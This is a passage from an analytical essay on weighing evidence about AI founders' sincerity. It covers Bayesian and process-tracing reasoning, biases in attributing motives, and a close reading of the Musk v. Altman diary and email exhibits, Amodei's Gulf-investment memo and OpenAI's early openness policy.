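All the bad lines the opponent found would be more useful than the worst one alone. In the example, a sincere founder would write about three bad lines in 3,000 pages and an insincere one about nine, so the number of bad lines helps to distinguish them even though the existence of one doesn't. If the opponent has every reason to ruin the founders, has read everything they wrote, and can offer only a joke about money, that also counts slightly in their favour.

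A company that releases its own emails also selects them, but it picks the ones that make it look good. If its lawyers choose a warm message about humanity from ten years of correspondence, that message is very weak evidence that the founders were sincere.

Selection can also distort comparisons between companies. Musk's lawsuit exposed the private writing of OpenAI's founders but not of their rivals. A reader who counts embarrassing quotations will therefore conclude that OpenAI's founders were the least sincere, though the count may only reflect whose messages the court made public.

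### Several lines from one conversation

Accusers usually quote more than one line. Suppose the opponent publishes three from the same email thread, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.6 taken alone. The ratios can be multiplied only if the lines are independent under each explanation, meaning that knowing one wouldn't change the probability of the others. In that case, the combined ratio would be about 4.1, which would raise the probability of insincerity from 0.31 to 0.65.

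Lines from one thread almost never meet that condition. If a founder was furious with a donor that evening, or he and a colleague were talking through a plan they later rejected, one bitter remark makes the next one likely whether or not he was sincere. A reader should ask how probable the second line is under each explanation, given the first. These probabilities will often be nearly equal, in which case the second and third lines add almost no evidence and the probability of insincerity stays close to 0.42.

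The mistake is worse with strong evidence. If someone splits the founding-era note into three sentences and gives each a likelihood ratio of 10, the probability of insincerity rises to 0.998 instead of 0.82, without any new evidence.

Separate sources can also depend on each other. Fairfield and Charman describe an informant who, in December, tells a researcher a story that a newspaper had printed in May. The informant may have got it from the newspaper. When three former employees all say that a founder "never cared about safety", their agreement is much better evidence if they worked with him in different years than if they have spent years discussing him with each other.

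### Four tests from political science

Political scientists use process tracing to work out why a single event happened, by checking detailed evidence against rival explanations. In 1997, Stephen Van Evera sorted such evidence into four kinds of test, and *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) sets out what follows when an explanation passes or fails each one.

| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails |
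|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | It gains a little support | It loses a little |
| Hoop | It stays in the running | It is out |
| Smoking gun | It is confirmed | It loses some support |
| Doubly decisive | It is confirmed and its rivals are out | It is out |

A founder's old blog posts about the dangers of AI are weak evidence that he started his company out of fear for humanity. A person can worry in public for years and then start a company for the money, and a founder who never blogged may have worried just as much.

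The claim that the founder acted out of fear for humanity also has to pass a hoop test, because it can be true only if he believed AI was dangerous when he started the company. If his diary for that year shows that he thought the idea was silly, fear for humanity wasn't his motive. If it shows that he was worried, the explanation survives, but so do many others, including that he wanted to make money.

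If a founder wrote to his brother, who had no stake in the matter, that he would rather have stayed in his old job but couldn't bear to leave AI to people who ignored the danger, the message would be a smoking gun for his sincerity. A founder who only wanted to be rich would have had little reason to write it. The absence of such a message would mean little, because many founders who fear AI never write to their brothers about it.

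Doubly decisive tests, which settle a claim whichever way they come out, are rare for motives because a motive need not leave a trace. They are easier to imagine for a secret deal, though the evidence they need is unlikely to be found. Suppose a founder is accused of selling his company's safety promise to its first investor out of greed, and the investor paid bribes only against signed receipts stating what the money was for. If a complete file of receipts includes one signed by the founder, he took a bribe, whether or not it was what moved him. If it includes none, the accusation of bribery fails.

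Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, because the same evidence can fall into different categories depending on what the researcher already knows. Mahoney, another political scientist, notes that hoop tests and smoking guns become straws in the wind when there is enough doubt about them. The diary would lose most of its value as evidence if the founder had known that his investors would read it.

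Fairfield and Charman would drop the categories because Bayes' rule already treats them as differences of degree. Suppose a founder who feared AI would have mentioned the danger in his diary with a probability of 0.99, and a founder with other motives would have done so with a probability of 0.5. Looking for the entry is then a hoop test, because finding it favours fear by only about 2 to 1, while its absence counts against fear by 50 to 1. The founding-era note in the worked example is a smoking gun, because finding it favours insincerity by 10 to 1, while its absence counts against insincerity by only about 1.2 to 1.

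They also propose measuring the strength of evidence in decibels, like sound:

weight of evidence = 10 × log₁₀(likelihood ratio)

Fairfield and Charman would call evidence decisive at roughly 30 decibels, a ratio of 1,000 to 1. The note comes to 10 decibels, and the damaging line the opponent found comes to 2. The organisation's abandonment of its aim comes to 0, because it doesn't favour either "aim changed" or "insincere from the start" over the other. The scale is a good corrective to talk of smoking guns. Fairfield and Charman point out that a textbook illustration of one, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.05 under the two hypotheses, reaches only 6 decibels.

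Mixed motives, such as wanting both safety and money, are a problem for any method that tests explanations against each other. In a note added to his article in 2019, Collier credited Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations don't always exclude each other. Fairfield and Charman solve this by dividing the possibilities more finely. For presidents who broke their promises to voters on trade, they list five: the president acted predominantly for the voters' good, mostly for their good, equally for their good and for private gain, mostly for private gain, or predominantly for private gain. The same five grades would work for a founder's motives. Fairfield and Charman concede that the line between "mostly" and "predominantly" is hard to draw exactly, but using these grades is still better than asking whether a founder acted for humanity or for money.

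### How observers judge too harshly

Most people judge founders by mental shortcuts rather than calculation. One of the earliest that psychologists identified is what Harold Kelley called the discounting principle: people give a cause less weight in explaining an effect when other possible causes are also present (Pirok (1983), in *Two Sources of Influence Related to the Use of the Discounting Principle*, quotes his 1973 version). When they learn that a founder stood to become a billionaire, they give less weight to concern for safety as an explanation of his actions.

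It is rational to be somewhat less confident that a founder was concerned about AI after learning that he wanted to be rich. Suppose that half of all potential founders are seriously concerned about AI, that half badly want to be rich, and that the two motives are unrelated. Suppose also that people start an AI company if they have at least one of these motives, and not otherwise. Three quarters of them will then start one, and two thirds of those founders will be concerned about AI. If an observer learns that a particular founder badly wanted to be rich, the probability that he was also concerned drops from two thirds to one half.

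Learning that the founder is greedy returns the probability that he is concerned about safety to one half, where it started. His greed cancels the evidence that starting the company had provided, but it isn't evidence against his concern. If starting an AI company is so hard that nobody does it without both motives, the observer shouldn't discount his concern at all, because starting the company shows that he had both.

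Shaklee and Fischhoff (1977) concluded from a series of experiments that people look for causes until they have enough to explain an event, then ignore or dismiss the rest. Participants did this less when the researchers motivated them more and confronted them with their own discounting. A critic who finds that a founder's shares are worth billions, and looks for no other motive, follows the same pattern.

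People also expect others to be more self-serving than they are. Kruger and Gilovich (1999), in *"Naive cynicism" in everyday theories of responsibility assessment*, asked married couples, video game players, debaters and darts players to divide responsibility for good and bad things they had done jointly, and to estimate how others would divide it. According to *Lower that cynical finger…and consider pointing it at yourself!*, a student's summary from Colby College, spouses expected each other to claim too much credit for things like resolving conflicts and to accept too little blame for things like unpaid bills. But people accepted blame for bad outcomes more readily than they claimed credit for good ones. Co-founders who have fallen out make similar guesses about each other, though founding a company is very different from sharing blame for an unpaid bill.

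*Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* (Pronin, Gilovich and Ross, 2004) reviews several studies that bear more directly on the charge against founders. Heath (1999) found that workers thought money was other people's main motive at work, but said they themselves cared more about things like learning new skills. In studies by Miller and Ratner (1998), participants overestimated how much payment would influence prospective blood donors. An outsider who assumes that AI researchers are motivated by money may be making the same mistake.

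However, the review also includes a study that supports the cynics. Epley and Dunning (2000) asked students to predict how they and their peers would respond to a charity drive that sold flowers on campus. The students expected self-interest to affect their peers considerably and themselves only a little. They were roughly right about their peers but wrong about themselves. If founders are like those students, outsiders may judge a founder's selfishness better than the founder does.

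People also overestimate how dishonest others are. Martuza, Thorbjørnsen and Sjåstad (2024), in *People Overestimate the Dishonesty of Others*, gave people a chance to cheat for money without consequences and asked them what share of others would do so. A fuller version, *Beliefs versus Reality*, combines 8,126 responses from 31 comparisons. On average, people's guesses were 13.6 percentage points too high. About 64% of participants overestimated dishonesty by five points or more, and 25% underestimated it.

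This is a modest reason to distrust a high prior for insincerity that rests on a general feeling that people lie. It is only modest because founders of AI companies aren't a random sample of people, and they have far more money at stake than a bonus in an experiment.

Opponents are especially bad at judging each other's motives. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict* (Waytz, Young and Ginges, 2014), 285 American Democrats and Republicans each rated how much one of the two parties was motivated by love of its own side and by hatred of the other. Those rating their own party gave love an average of 4.47 and hate 3.63, while those rating the opposing party gave love 3.53 and hate 4.56. Samples of 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians showed the same pattern when judging their own side and the other, although the Palestinians rated their own side's love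 only slightly above its hate, at 3.34 to 3.29.

Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way and do not claim that every answer was wrong. But two sides can hardly both be right when each believes that it acts mainly from love and the other mainly from hate. In Boston College's *BC psychologist points to motive attribution as prime factor*, Young attributes this to a selection effect. People see their own group's acts of care every day, but see their rivals only "during moments of heated conflict". Musk and Altman now deal with each other mostly through lawyers, and many critics of AI companies know the founders mainly from product launches and scandals. All of them may be making the same error, although nobody in these studies was judging a company.

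Waytz and colleagues found that asking Israelis to take a typical Palestinian's perspective, or to empathise with one, did not change the ratings. In a further study of 331 Americans, however, offering payment for accuracy led participants to attribute less hate and more love to the opposing party. Participants with no incentive rated its hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those offered payment rated its hate at 4.35 and its love at 4.70.

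### How admirers judge too kindly

Admirers make the opposite mistake and tend to see a founder's broken promise as a painful necessity. The Democrats and Republicans who thought the worst of their opponents also thought well of their own party, and people who have joined a founder's company or staked their reputation on him are on his side in much the same way. Their mistake matters just as much, because a founder's admirers include the staff, donors and investors whose trust he needs to build the company.

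Young's selection effect applies here too. Employees know far more about the founder than his critics do, but they see a biased sample of his behaviour. They see him comfort a colleague or lie awake over a safety problem on a company retreat, but few of them see him negotiate with investors.

Listeners also take statements at face value when there is an obvious reason not to. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) reports an experiment in which students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and estimated what the writers really thought. Some students were told that the writer had not chosen which side to defend. On a scale of support for Castro from 10 to 70, they still rated the writers of pro-Castro essays at about 44 and the writers of anti-Castro essays at about 23. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias. Observers infer that people believe what they say or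 do, even when almost anyone in the same situation would have said or done the same.

The head of an AI safety company has to say at every conference and in every interview that safety matters, whatever he privately thinks. Even when these statements convince an audience that he believes them, they are probably better evidence of what his job requires than of what he believes.

People who admire a speaker can mistake his conviction for proof. Pronin and colleagues imagine a listener who concedes that a Reverend Weems offered little evidence for his argument but is won over because "his honesty and moral conviction shone through". The listener may check himself for bias and find none, since people usually can't feel their own biases. Von Hippel and Trivers's theory implies that a founder who had deceived himself would seem just as honest and convinced.

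Discounting can also work in a founder's favour. An admirer who finds the founder's fear of what AI could do to humanity sufficient to explain his actions may dismiss the possibility that he also wanted power. But in the example with the two motives, learning that a founder was concerned about AI brings the probability that he badly wanted to be rich back to one half, not to zero.

Sometimes admirers know that a leader deceives people and like him for it. Chicago Booth describes a framework by Huppert and Levine for when people value dishonesty in leaders, using the example of Bill Belichick, the coach of the New England Patriots. Sportswriters voted him coach of the year in 2007, the season the league fined him over the secret filming of an opponent's signals. Fans of an AI founder may likewise know that he misled a rival or a regulator and think it a clever move for the right side. They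 tend to assume that he would never deceive them, but his willingness to deceive others for the mission is a reason to doubt that.

If an event would make an explanation more probable, its absence must make that explanation less probable. This follows from Bayes' rule, and both cynics and admirers can use it to test their own reasoning. In the worked example, abandoning the aim raised the probability of insincerity from 0.2 to 0.31. Had the organisation kept its aim, the probability would have fallen to 0.05. The average of these two results, weighted by the probability of each outcome (0.58 and 0.42), is 0.2, the outsider's starting estimate.

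A cynic who would have dismissed a kept promise as good public relations can't treat a broken one as evidence of insincerity. If he thinks sincere and insincere founders were equally likely to keep the promise, he must also think they were equally likely to break it. Likewise, an admirer who praised a company's published research as proof of its openness has to count it against the company if it stops publishing. It is easier to be consistent before the event than after it, so before a company decides whether to delay a profitable model over a safety problem, a critic and an admirer of its founder could each write down how likely a delay would be if he is sincere and how likely if he isn't.

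## What private emails and diaries show

In 2017, while OpenAI's founders argued about adding a for-profit company, Greg Brockman typed notes to himself about it. Musk's lawyers obtained the notes for his lawsuit and quoted them as evidence that Brockman and Altman had deceived Musk. The quoted lines sound terrible. Some sound much less so once the reader knows what the founders were discussing that day, but others still look bad.

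### The autumn of 2017 at OpenAI

By the summer of 2017 the founders expected to need far more money than donors would give, and they openly discussed a for-profit company among themselves. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* reports that in July Brockman emailed Musk a rough plan for a research nonprofit until the end of the year, followed by a for-profit for research and hardware from 2018. Musk was also interested, and on a September call he said they had to work out how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", perhaps a B-corp, the founders' name for a public benefit corporation. Notes of the call appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), a reply to Musk's court filings. Musk then created a public benefit corporation in OpenAI's name, and its certificate, dated 15 September, is listed in *Evidence exhibits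 elon musk sam altman openai trial*.

The founders could not agree on who would control the new company. Brockman and Sutskever proposed that Musk own 51.2% of it and that they and Altman own about 11% each. Musk wanted to appoint four directors and wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", though he expected this to change quickly. Brockman and Sutskever replied by email that he could end up with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". In the same email they told Altman, with whom they had worked for almost two years, that they did not understand why he cared so much about being chief executive, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation.

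Musk ended the talks on 20 September, writing, "Guys, I've had enough." He told them they could either leave and start something themselves or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit", and that he would provide no more money until they firmly committed to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman told Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who carried messages between the two sides, that he would like to continue with the nonprofit structure.

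In early October, by OpenAI's account, Zilis said Musk was asking for two more board seats, a promise that the others would not quit for some time, and another that they would not poach staff if they later left. Brockman and Sutskever considered these terms but never accepted them. On 6 November they discussed what to do, and also met Musk and told him they would try to raise more donations. Brockman wrote a long diary entry about that day, and within days he was writing about a for-profit again.

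In January 2018 Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would try its best to remain a nonprofit, because the moral high ground was its biggest tool. Musk resigned from the board on 20 February, and OpenAI announced its for-profit arm almost 13 months later.

### Two notes about billions

In the earliest of the disputed notes, Brockman wrote that this was their only chance "to get out from Elon" and wondered whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. Then he asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He added that Musk's terms would destroy both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics".

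Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, used the note to argue that Brockman was already looking for a way to get rich. Brockman testified that the note was an "expression of a frustration, not a plan", according to Luciano-Adams in *OpenAI Co-Founder Greg Brockman Defends Company's For-Profit Pivot*. Local News Matters reported that he also said a billion dollars would have made the "blood, sweat and tears" worthwhile. He had been franker in his deposition, the sworn questioning before the trial, where he agreed that becoming a billionaire was a secondary motivation and that "it definitely mattered", according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). OpenAI's January reply left the note out.

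The wording supports Musk's side on motive. Brockman asked a plain question about his own wealth, he wasn't writing for an audience, and he later conceded the point under oath. But he also worried in the same note about who would lead OpenAI, so the note is good evidence that his motives were mixed, but not that he had lied to anybody.

Whether Brockman's diary entry about making $1 billion could help prove a lie depends on when he wrote it. It would look like evidence of fraud if he wrote it the same week he promised a nonprofit, but like part of the bargaining if everyone was openly negotiating over shares at the time. Accounts of the date differ. Molo presented the entry as coming from August 2017, according to Local News Matters, while the judge's order on FindLaw gives September. Atkins (2026), in *What Will Take Me To $1B?*, put it just days after Brockman had told Musk that OpenAI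 would remain a nonprofit, and Luciano-Adams wrote of a six-day gap.

The note's contents fit the earlier dates better. Musk's terms could have ruined "the economics" only while the founders were dividing up a for-profit company, and he broke off those talks on 20 September. Brockman had proposed an 11% stake for himself, which would have made him a billionaire once the company was worth about $9 billion. The reporters may have been thinking of a different entry, which Brockman did write a few days after reassuring Musk in November.

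In that later entry, under the heading "our plan", Brockman wrote that "it would be nice to be making the billions" and that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". Musk's side can read these lines as evidence of greed and a secret plan. OpenAI did not discuss them either. However, on 6 November Brockman had recorded Zilis asking how they would "raise the billions in the non-profit", so a few days later "the billions" may have meant the company's revenue rather than his own fortune, though the wording fits both readings.

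It matters more that he was considering a for-profit so soon after telling Musk they would try donations. He and Sutskever had been honest with Musk if they were deciding what to do in case fundraising failed, but if they had already given up on donations, they had either not been honest or stopped being honest within a week. "Maybe" suggests they had not decided, while "our plan" suggests they were getting close. The rest of the entry might show whether they had given up on donations.

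### "Then it was a lie"

On 6 November Brockman wrote that they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". Musk's lawyers presented this as Brockman worrying about how to hide the plan. The judge, who at that stage had to read the evidence in Musk's favour, thought the notes could suggest an intent to deceive.

The longer passage that OpenAI published makes that reading of the line much less likely. Brockman next drafted what they should tell Musk instead: "right now we have these concerns, we want to see the fundraising landscape". OpenAI explained that he and Sutskever were considering Musk's demand for a formal commitment, thought it would be deceptive to accept and then convert anyway, and so did not accept. The wording and the date both support OpenAI's explanation. Someone planning to lie doesn't usually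 start by rejecting the lie as dishonest. By Brockman's own record, they then told Musk that they wanted "to get more results in the non-profit and to fundraise there", which is close to what he had drafted.

But OpenAI's explanation doesn't account for another line in the entry. Brockman could not see them converting without "a very nasty fight", in which Musk would correctly say that they "weren't honest with him in the end" and had still wanted a for-profit, "just without him". OpenAI replied that Musk and his staff knew the others preferred a B-corp. That addresses the wish for a for-profit but not "just without him", which worried Brockman. A little earlier he had written that "the true answer is that we want him out", and OpenAI acknowledges that the founders "privately considered" removing Musk from the board.

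Brockman was predicting a quarrel that would follow if they converted, not confessing to something he had already done. But the line does show he knew they were keeping something from Musk that Musk would badly have wanted to know, while Musk was still paying for their office. On the evidence of this entry, Brockman avoided a direct lie but withheld the truth. Whether that counts as insincere depends on how much a founder is obliged to tell a donor who hasn't asked the right question.

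Brockman's note of 6 November is weaker evidence about the assurances given in September, more than six weeks earlier. He wrote, "Conclusion is we truly want the b-corp," which makes his earlier message to Zilis look false. But he also wrote there that they would rather have had the B-corp but preferred the nonprofit to joining Tesla, and he ranked a well-funded nonprofit second, ahead of quitting. Musk's ultimatum had offered only two choices, leaving or continuing as a nonprofit. Someone whose first choice was no longer available could truthfully say that he would like to continue.

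Altman's claim to be "enthusiastic" about the nonprofit is harder to defend. According to Brockman's notes, Altman said in November that his views were "weakly held" and that if the other two were not going to be happy with the nonprofit, they should "figure out the b-corp". He may have been keener in September, but he was probably being diplomatic.

A journal entry from 20 or 21 September would settle more than anything written in November. One may exist, since Piedmont Exedra reports that the journal ran to roughly a hundred typed pages for August and September alone, but the judge quoted nothing from those two days in her order. *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (Bloomberg Law, 2026), written after two weeks of testimony, also identified no conclusive document.

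### "Pretty morally bankrupt"

Brockman and Sutskever had expected a difficult meeting with Musk on 6 November, but it went well. Musk warned them that nobody would give a nonprofit the $10 billion they wanted, but told them to try. He also offered to take a lesser title if that would attract donors. Brockman wrote afterwards that it would "be wrong to steal the non-profit from him", and that converting it to a B-corp without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt. and he's really not an idiot".

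Anyone who thinks that Brockman later did exactly that will find this line the most damaging. It has also been misquoted. *The OpenAI trial and the end of ‘informal’ communications* (Rubinowitz, 2026) quotes Brockman as writing that he was "wrong to steal the nonprofit", as if he were confessing to a theft. But nobody had converted the nonprofit when he wrote the line in November 2017, and he was giving himself a reason not to do it.

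OpenAI took the line as evidence of conscience. It quoted Sutskever's view, from the same entry, that "we morally should not be kicking elon out", and pointed out that they did not remove him. At the trial Brockman said he had been thinking about voting Musk off the board, and *I Actually Thought He Was Going to Hit Me* reports his testimony that Sutskever and Altman considered it too. In Luciano-Adams's account, Brockman told the court that removing Musk would have served the mission but made it "hard to look at yourself in the mirror".

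That explanation is believable but narrower than what he wrote. Brockman mentioned the conversion as well as the removal, and OpenAI did convert without Musk in 2019. By then Musk had resigned of his own accord, and Altman had sent him the draft terms in August 2018 and a draft announcement the following March. Musk replied to neither. But the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him about the details of the profit cap or the transfer of substantially all of OpenAI's assets out of the nonprofit. The 2019 conversion was fairly close to what Brockman had called morally bankrupt if the others kept the plan from Musk until he had left, but not if he left knowing what would probably happen.

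Brockman's general defence was that the journal was a "stream of thought" in which he tried to "puzzle things out", and even contained contradictions. The entry for 6 November supports this, since in it he both wanted Musk gone and thought it wrong to push him out. But the same defence applies to the lines that help him, so if "we want him out" was a passing thought, "morally bankrupt" may have been one too.

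### What the notes say about 2015

Brockman wrote all of this about two years after the founding, so it may not show whether he never meant the nonprofit to last or changed his mind when he saw what computing power would cost.

Some of the wording slightly favours a change of mind over a plan made in 2015. Brockman wrote of the B-corp, "It's not super clear how we get there," and later, "we've been thinking that maybe we should flip". People carrying out an existing plan don't usually sound so undecided. In any case, the notes are mostly about the nonprofit form. A founder could drop that and still want AI to benefit everyone, as Brockman says he does.

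Messages from 2015 are better evidence of what the founders first intended. In a June exchange included in Field's list, Altman suggested to Musk that a foundation should own the technology, and that researchers should get a financial reward "uncorrelated to what they build", to reduce conflicts of interest. It counts in Altman's favour that he was worrying about such conflicts before OpenAI existed, but it counts for less because he was writing to Musk, who he hoped would fund it.

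In January 2016, a month after the launch, Sutskever wrote an email about becoming less open as AI advanced, so it too is closer to the founding than anything in Brockman's notes.

Musk's private messages complicate his account of the founding bargain. In December 2016 he told colleagues at Neuralink, his brain-implant company, that making OpenAI a nonprofit "might, in hindsight, have been the wrong move". He had no need to impress them on that subject, so the remark is fairly good evidence that he was not attached to the nonprofit form for its own sake. He could still have sincerely objected to other people getting rich from his donations.

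### Amodei's memo on Gulf money

Anthropic's most revealing leak so far is a Slack message to staff, published by WIRED in July 2025, in which Dario Amodei discussed seeking investment from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. He acknowledged that this would probably enrich "dictators". "This is a real downside and I'm not thrilled about it," he wrote. But he thought that "No bad person should ever benefit from our success" was a difficult principle to run a business on.

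He argued that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier of AI without money from the Gulf states, which had perhaps $100 billion or more to invest and were already funding its rivals. He proposed accepting money that gave investors no control over the company, while continuing to oppose large AI training centres in the region. He predicted that outsiders would call this hypocrisy.

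In public, Amodei had argued that democracies should keep the lead in AI over authoritarian governments, most prominently in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). CNBC reported that when the bankrupt exchange FTX was selling its shares in Anthropic in 2024, Anthropic ruled out Saudi buyers on national security grounds. An Abu Dhabi state fund bought the largest block of those shares, so the company had not kept out all Gulf money.

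Compared with these statements, the memo shows Amodei loosening a limit while keeping his stated reason for it. He still thought that authoritarian governments should not control powerful AI, but he distinguished owning shares from hosting the computers. Critics can fairly reply that this distinction is convenient. Amodei conceded that investors who might put in more money later would gain some soft power over the company, and said that Anthropic should refuse if they asked for more than a return. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund joined its funding round that September. The memo therefore lets outsiders check whether Anthropic's position on Gulf data centres softens as Gulf investors put in more.

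Amodei's message to his staff is weaker evidence of his private thoughts than Brockman's notes are of Brockman's. He was writing to a large staff, many of whom had joined because they worried about AI, and he must have known that somebody might leak the message. To persuade them, he had to admit the moral drawbacks, whether or not they troubled him. But if he had cared only about money, he would have had little reason to tell his staff where to expect him to compromise.

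### Who was meant to read it

The value of a private text as evidence depends heavily on its intended reader. When Altman sent Musk the draft terms for the for-profit arm in August 2018, he wrote that he was "not doing this for the money anyway". He may well have meant it, but he was asking a former board member to look favourably on a for-profit, so he would probably have written something similar even if he hadn't. The same sentence in a diary, or in a message to a friend with no interest in OpenAI, would be much better evidence. Founders have to persuade each other too, so their confidential emails are often no better as evidence than sales pitches.

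Diaries can mislead because people use them to work through possibilities they would never act on, and tend to write when they are upset. A question ("what will take me to $1B?") shows what was on the writer's mind, a conditional ("if three months later") shows that he could imagine an outcome, and a ranked list shows what he would have preferred. None of these shows an intention by itself. The best evidence of intention is a private instruction that somebody carried out, such as a request to a lawyer to draft the papers.

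Private writing is most useful when it dates from the same days as the public statement it supposedly contradicts. Otherwise a reader can't tell a lie from a change of mind. Brockman's case shows that a week or two can matter a lot, and that even professional reporters can easily lose track of the dates.

It also matters who released the text and where they cut it. Musk's lawyers stopped quoting just before Brockman drafted an honest statement to Musk. OpenAI printed the missing lines but marked a cut of its own in the same entry and left out both notes about billions. Each side printed part of what the other left out, so a reader who wants the whole argument needs both versions, and should be most curious about what neither side printed.

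Finally, founders who write things down are at a disadvantage, because those who only think aloud leave nothing to quote. Nothing comparable from Altman's private files emerged in the case, and much of what the public knows about his views that November comes from Brockman's notes. If Altman had kept a journal, he might have looked better or worse than Brockman.

### Counting documents instead of quoting them

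OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking. ExxonMobil had made the same complaint in 2015, when journalists published old company papers on climate change, and invited the public to read the documents and decide. Harvard researchers Geoffrey Supran and Naomi Oreskes took up the invitation in *Assessing ExxonMobil's Climate Change Communications (1977–2014)* (2017).

They collected 187 documents: 32 internal papers, 72 peer-reviewed publications, 47 other publications and 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in The New York Times that looked like opinion pieces. They coded whether each document acknowledged or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused, that it was serious, and that it could be solved. A document could also do both, or take no position.

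After allowing for reasonable doubts, Supran and Oreskes found that 80% of the internal documents and 83% of the peer-reviewed papers acknowledged that climate change was real and human-caused. Only 12% of the advertorials did, while 81% expressed doubt. The more accessible a type of document was to the public, the more doubt it expressed. They concluded that the company had misled the public, but also credited its scientists with contributing to climate research.

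A gap of about 70 percentage points between what the company wrote internally and what it advertised is much harder to dismiss than a single damning memo. One gloomy scientist might have written the memo, but a gap that large is very unlikely to arise by chance. The method also counts documents that help the company, which an opponent's lawyer has no reason to quote.

ExxonMobil called the study "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for it. (One funder, the Rockefeller Family Fund, has campaigned against the company.) The company raised a more serious objection in a comment published in 2020. Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until they merged in 1999. Exxon's scientists had written most of the internal papers and research, while Mobil had placed most of the early advertisements, so part of the gap might reflect differences between the two companies rather than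 between one company's private and public views. Supran and Oreskes replied the same year with more documents and a separate analysis of each company, and concluded that Exxon, Mobil and ExxonMobil had each misled the public.

### What a study of AI companies would need

Researchers cannot yet repeat this properly for AI companies, mainly because they lack the internal documents. The exhibits in Musk's case come almost entirely from the circle around OpenAI, and lawyers chose them to win. A fair sample would follow a rule fixed in advance, such as including every message between directors that mentions publishing research and was sent within three months of a public statement on the subject. Someone other than the company or its opponents would have to apply the rule. A court could order this, or a company that was sure of its record could volunteer.

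The researchers would also need narrow claims to code, such as "we expect to remain a nonprofit", "we will publish our main results" and "this model is safe enough to release". "Benefits humanity" is too broad, because almost any document is compatible with it. For each claim, coders would record whether the writer affirmed it, doubted it or left it open, preferably without knowing which company the text came from or whether it was public. At least two people should code every document separately and report how often they disagreed, which would be quite often with Brockman's notes.

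Supran and Oreskes could compare ExxonMobil's statements with a growing body of climate science. A founder's intentions have no such outside record and can honestly change within a month, so a study of founders would have to match documents by date much more closely. It would also have to distinguish between authors, as ExxonMobil's objection shows. If a DeepMind researcher worries in an email about a model that Google's marketing department calls safe, the discrepancy may reflect the views of two groups of people who have never met.

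The gap could also run in either direction. ExxonMobil had an obvious interest in playing down the danger of its product, whereas an AI company might exaggerate danger to impress recruits or regulators and play it down for customers. Researchers could start studying these differences between audiences now, using only public texts. Anthropic's prospectus, job advertisements, submissions to governments and Amodei's essays all describe the risks of AI to different readers. Coding these texts would show whether the company describes the same danger to potential recruits and investors, though it would not reveal what Amodei privately believes.

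## Safety and openness as recruiting and fundraising language

On 2 January 2016, three weeks after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever told his co-founders by email that OpenAI would not have to stay open. He wrote that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Critics quote this line more than any other to argue that the founders used openness to lure researchers.

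Sutskever was responding to a warning from a rival, Demis Hassabis, who had told Musk that morning that open-sourcing AI was "actually very dangerous" and would not magically solve the safety problem. Internal Tech Emails' *Steve Jobs and hiring* (2026) prints the whole email chain. Hassabis linked to an article by the blogger Scott Alexander, which Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open* reproduces. Alexander imagined a world so afraid of one country monopolising atomic weapons that its elites send every household instructions for building a bomb, and both hemispheres are in ruins within a week.

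Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever, Altman and Brockman within minutes. Sutskever largely accepted Alexander's argument. He wrote that open-sourcing everything would help "someone unscrupulous" with enough hardware to build unsafe AI, if AI improved from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly (a "hard takeoff") and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later, copying in Altman and Brockman.

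### Bait, or a policy with an end date?

Critics think OpenAI's founders advertised openness to attract researchers while planning to withdraw it. TheWrap's *After Elon Musk's Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI* takes this view and paraphrases Sutskever as calling open source mostly a "recruiting ploy". He did not write "ploy", and a recruiting strategy can be honest. A kinder reading is that the founders thought sharing would be useful for some years, partly because good researchers like to publish, but would later become too dangerous.

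The email fits both readings, so we have to look at what the founders planned before the launch and what they told the people they hired. In June 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that they would have "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". In November he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity, and mentioning this rule in researchers' employment contracts. The founders had therefore considered limits on openness well before Hassabis complained.

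OpenAI's founders were less careful in public. On its website, OpenAI promised to strongly encourage researchers to publish. Altman told the journalist Steven Levy that AI should be "made freely available to everyone", according to Elektor Magazine's *OpenAI*. In the same interview, Musk said that the best defence against misuse was "to empower as many people as possible to have AI", as quoted in The Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. The launch website hinted at a limit with the words "as is possible safely", as did OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, which committed it to open-source its technology only "when applicable". But few applicants would have taken either phrase to mean that they might one day have to stop publishing.

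The founders soon became more explicit that OpenAI might keep some research private. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact checker at Wired, saying that giving away research was the best approach in the short term but that it might later be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". Musk approved the draft. On an early "About" page, OpenAI said that it would not keep information private "for private benefit" but expected to create formal processes for keeping some technologies private for safety. The page probably dates from the second half of 2017, because it gives the number of staff as 60.

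This is fairly strong evidence against the bait reading, since people who set out to mislead recruits don't usually explain their plan to a magazine within three months. It doesn't completely clear the founders, because some researchers joined on the strength of the launch statements. Unless Altman's clause made it into their contracts, they may not have known that the founders expected openness to end. They would probably have cared more about that expectation than about the founders' reasons for sharing.

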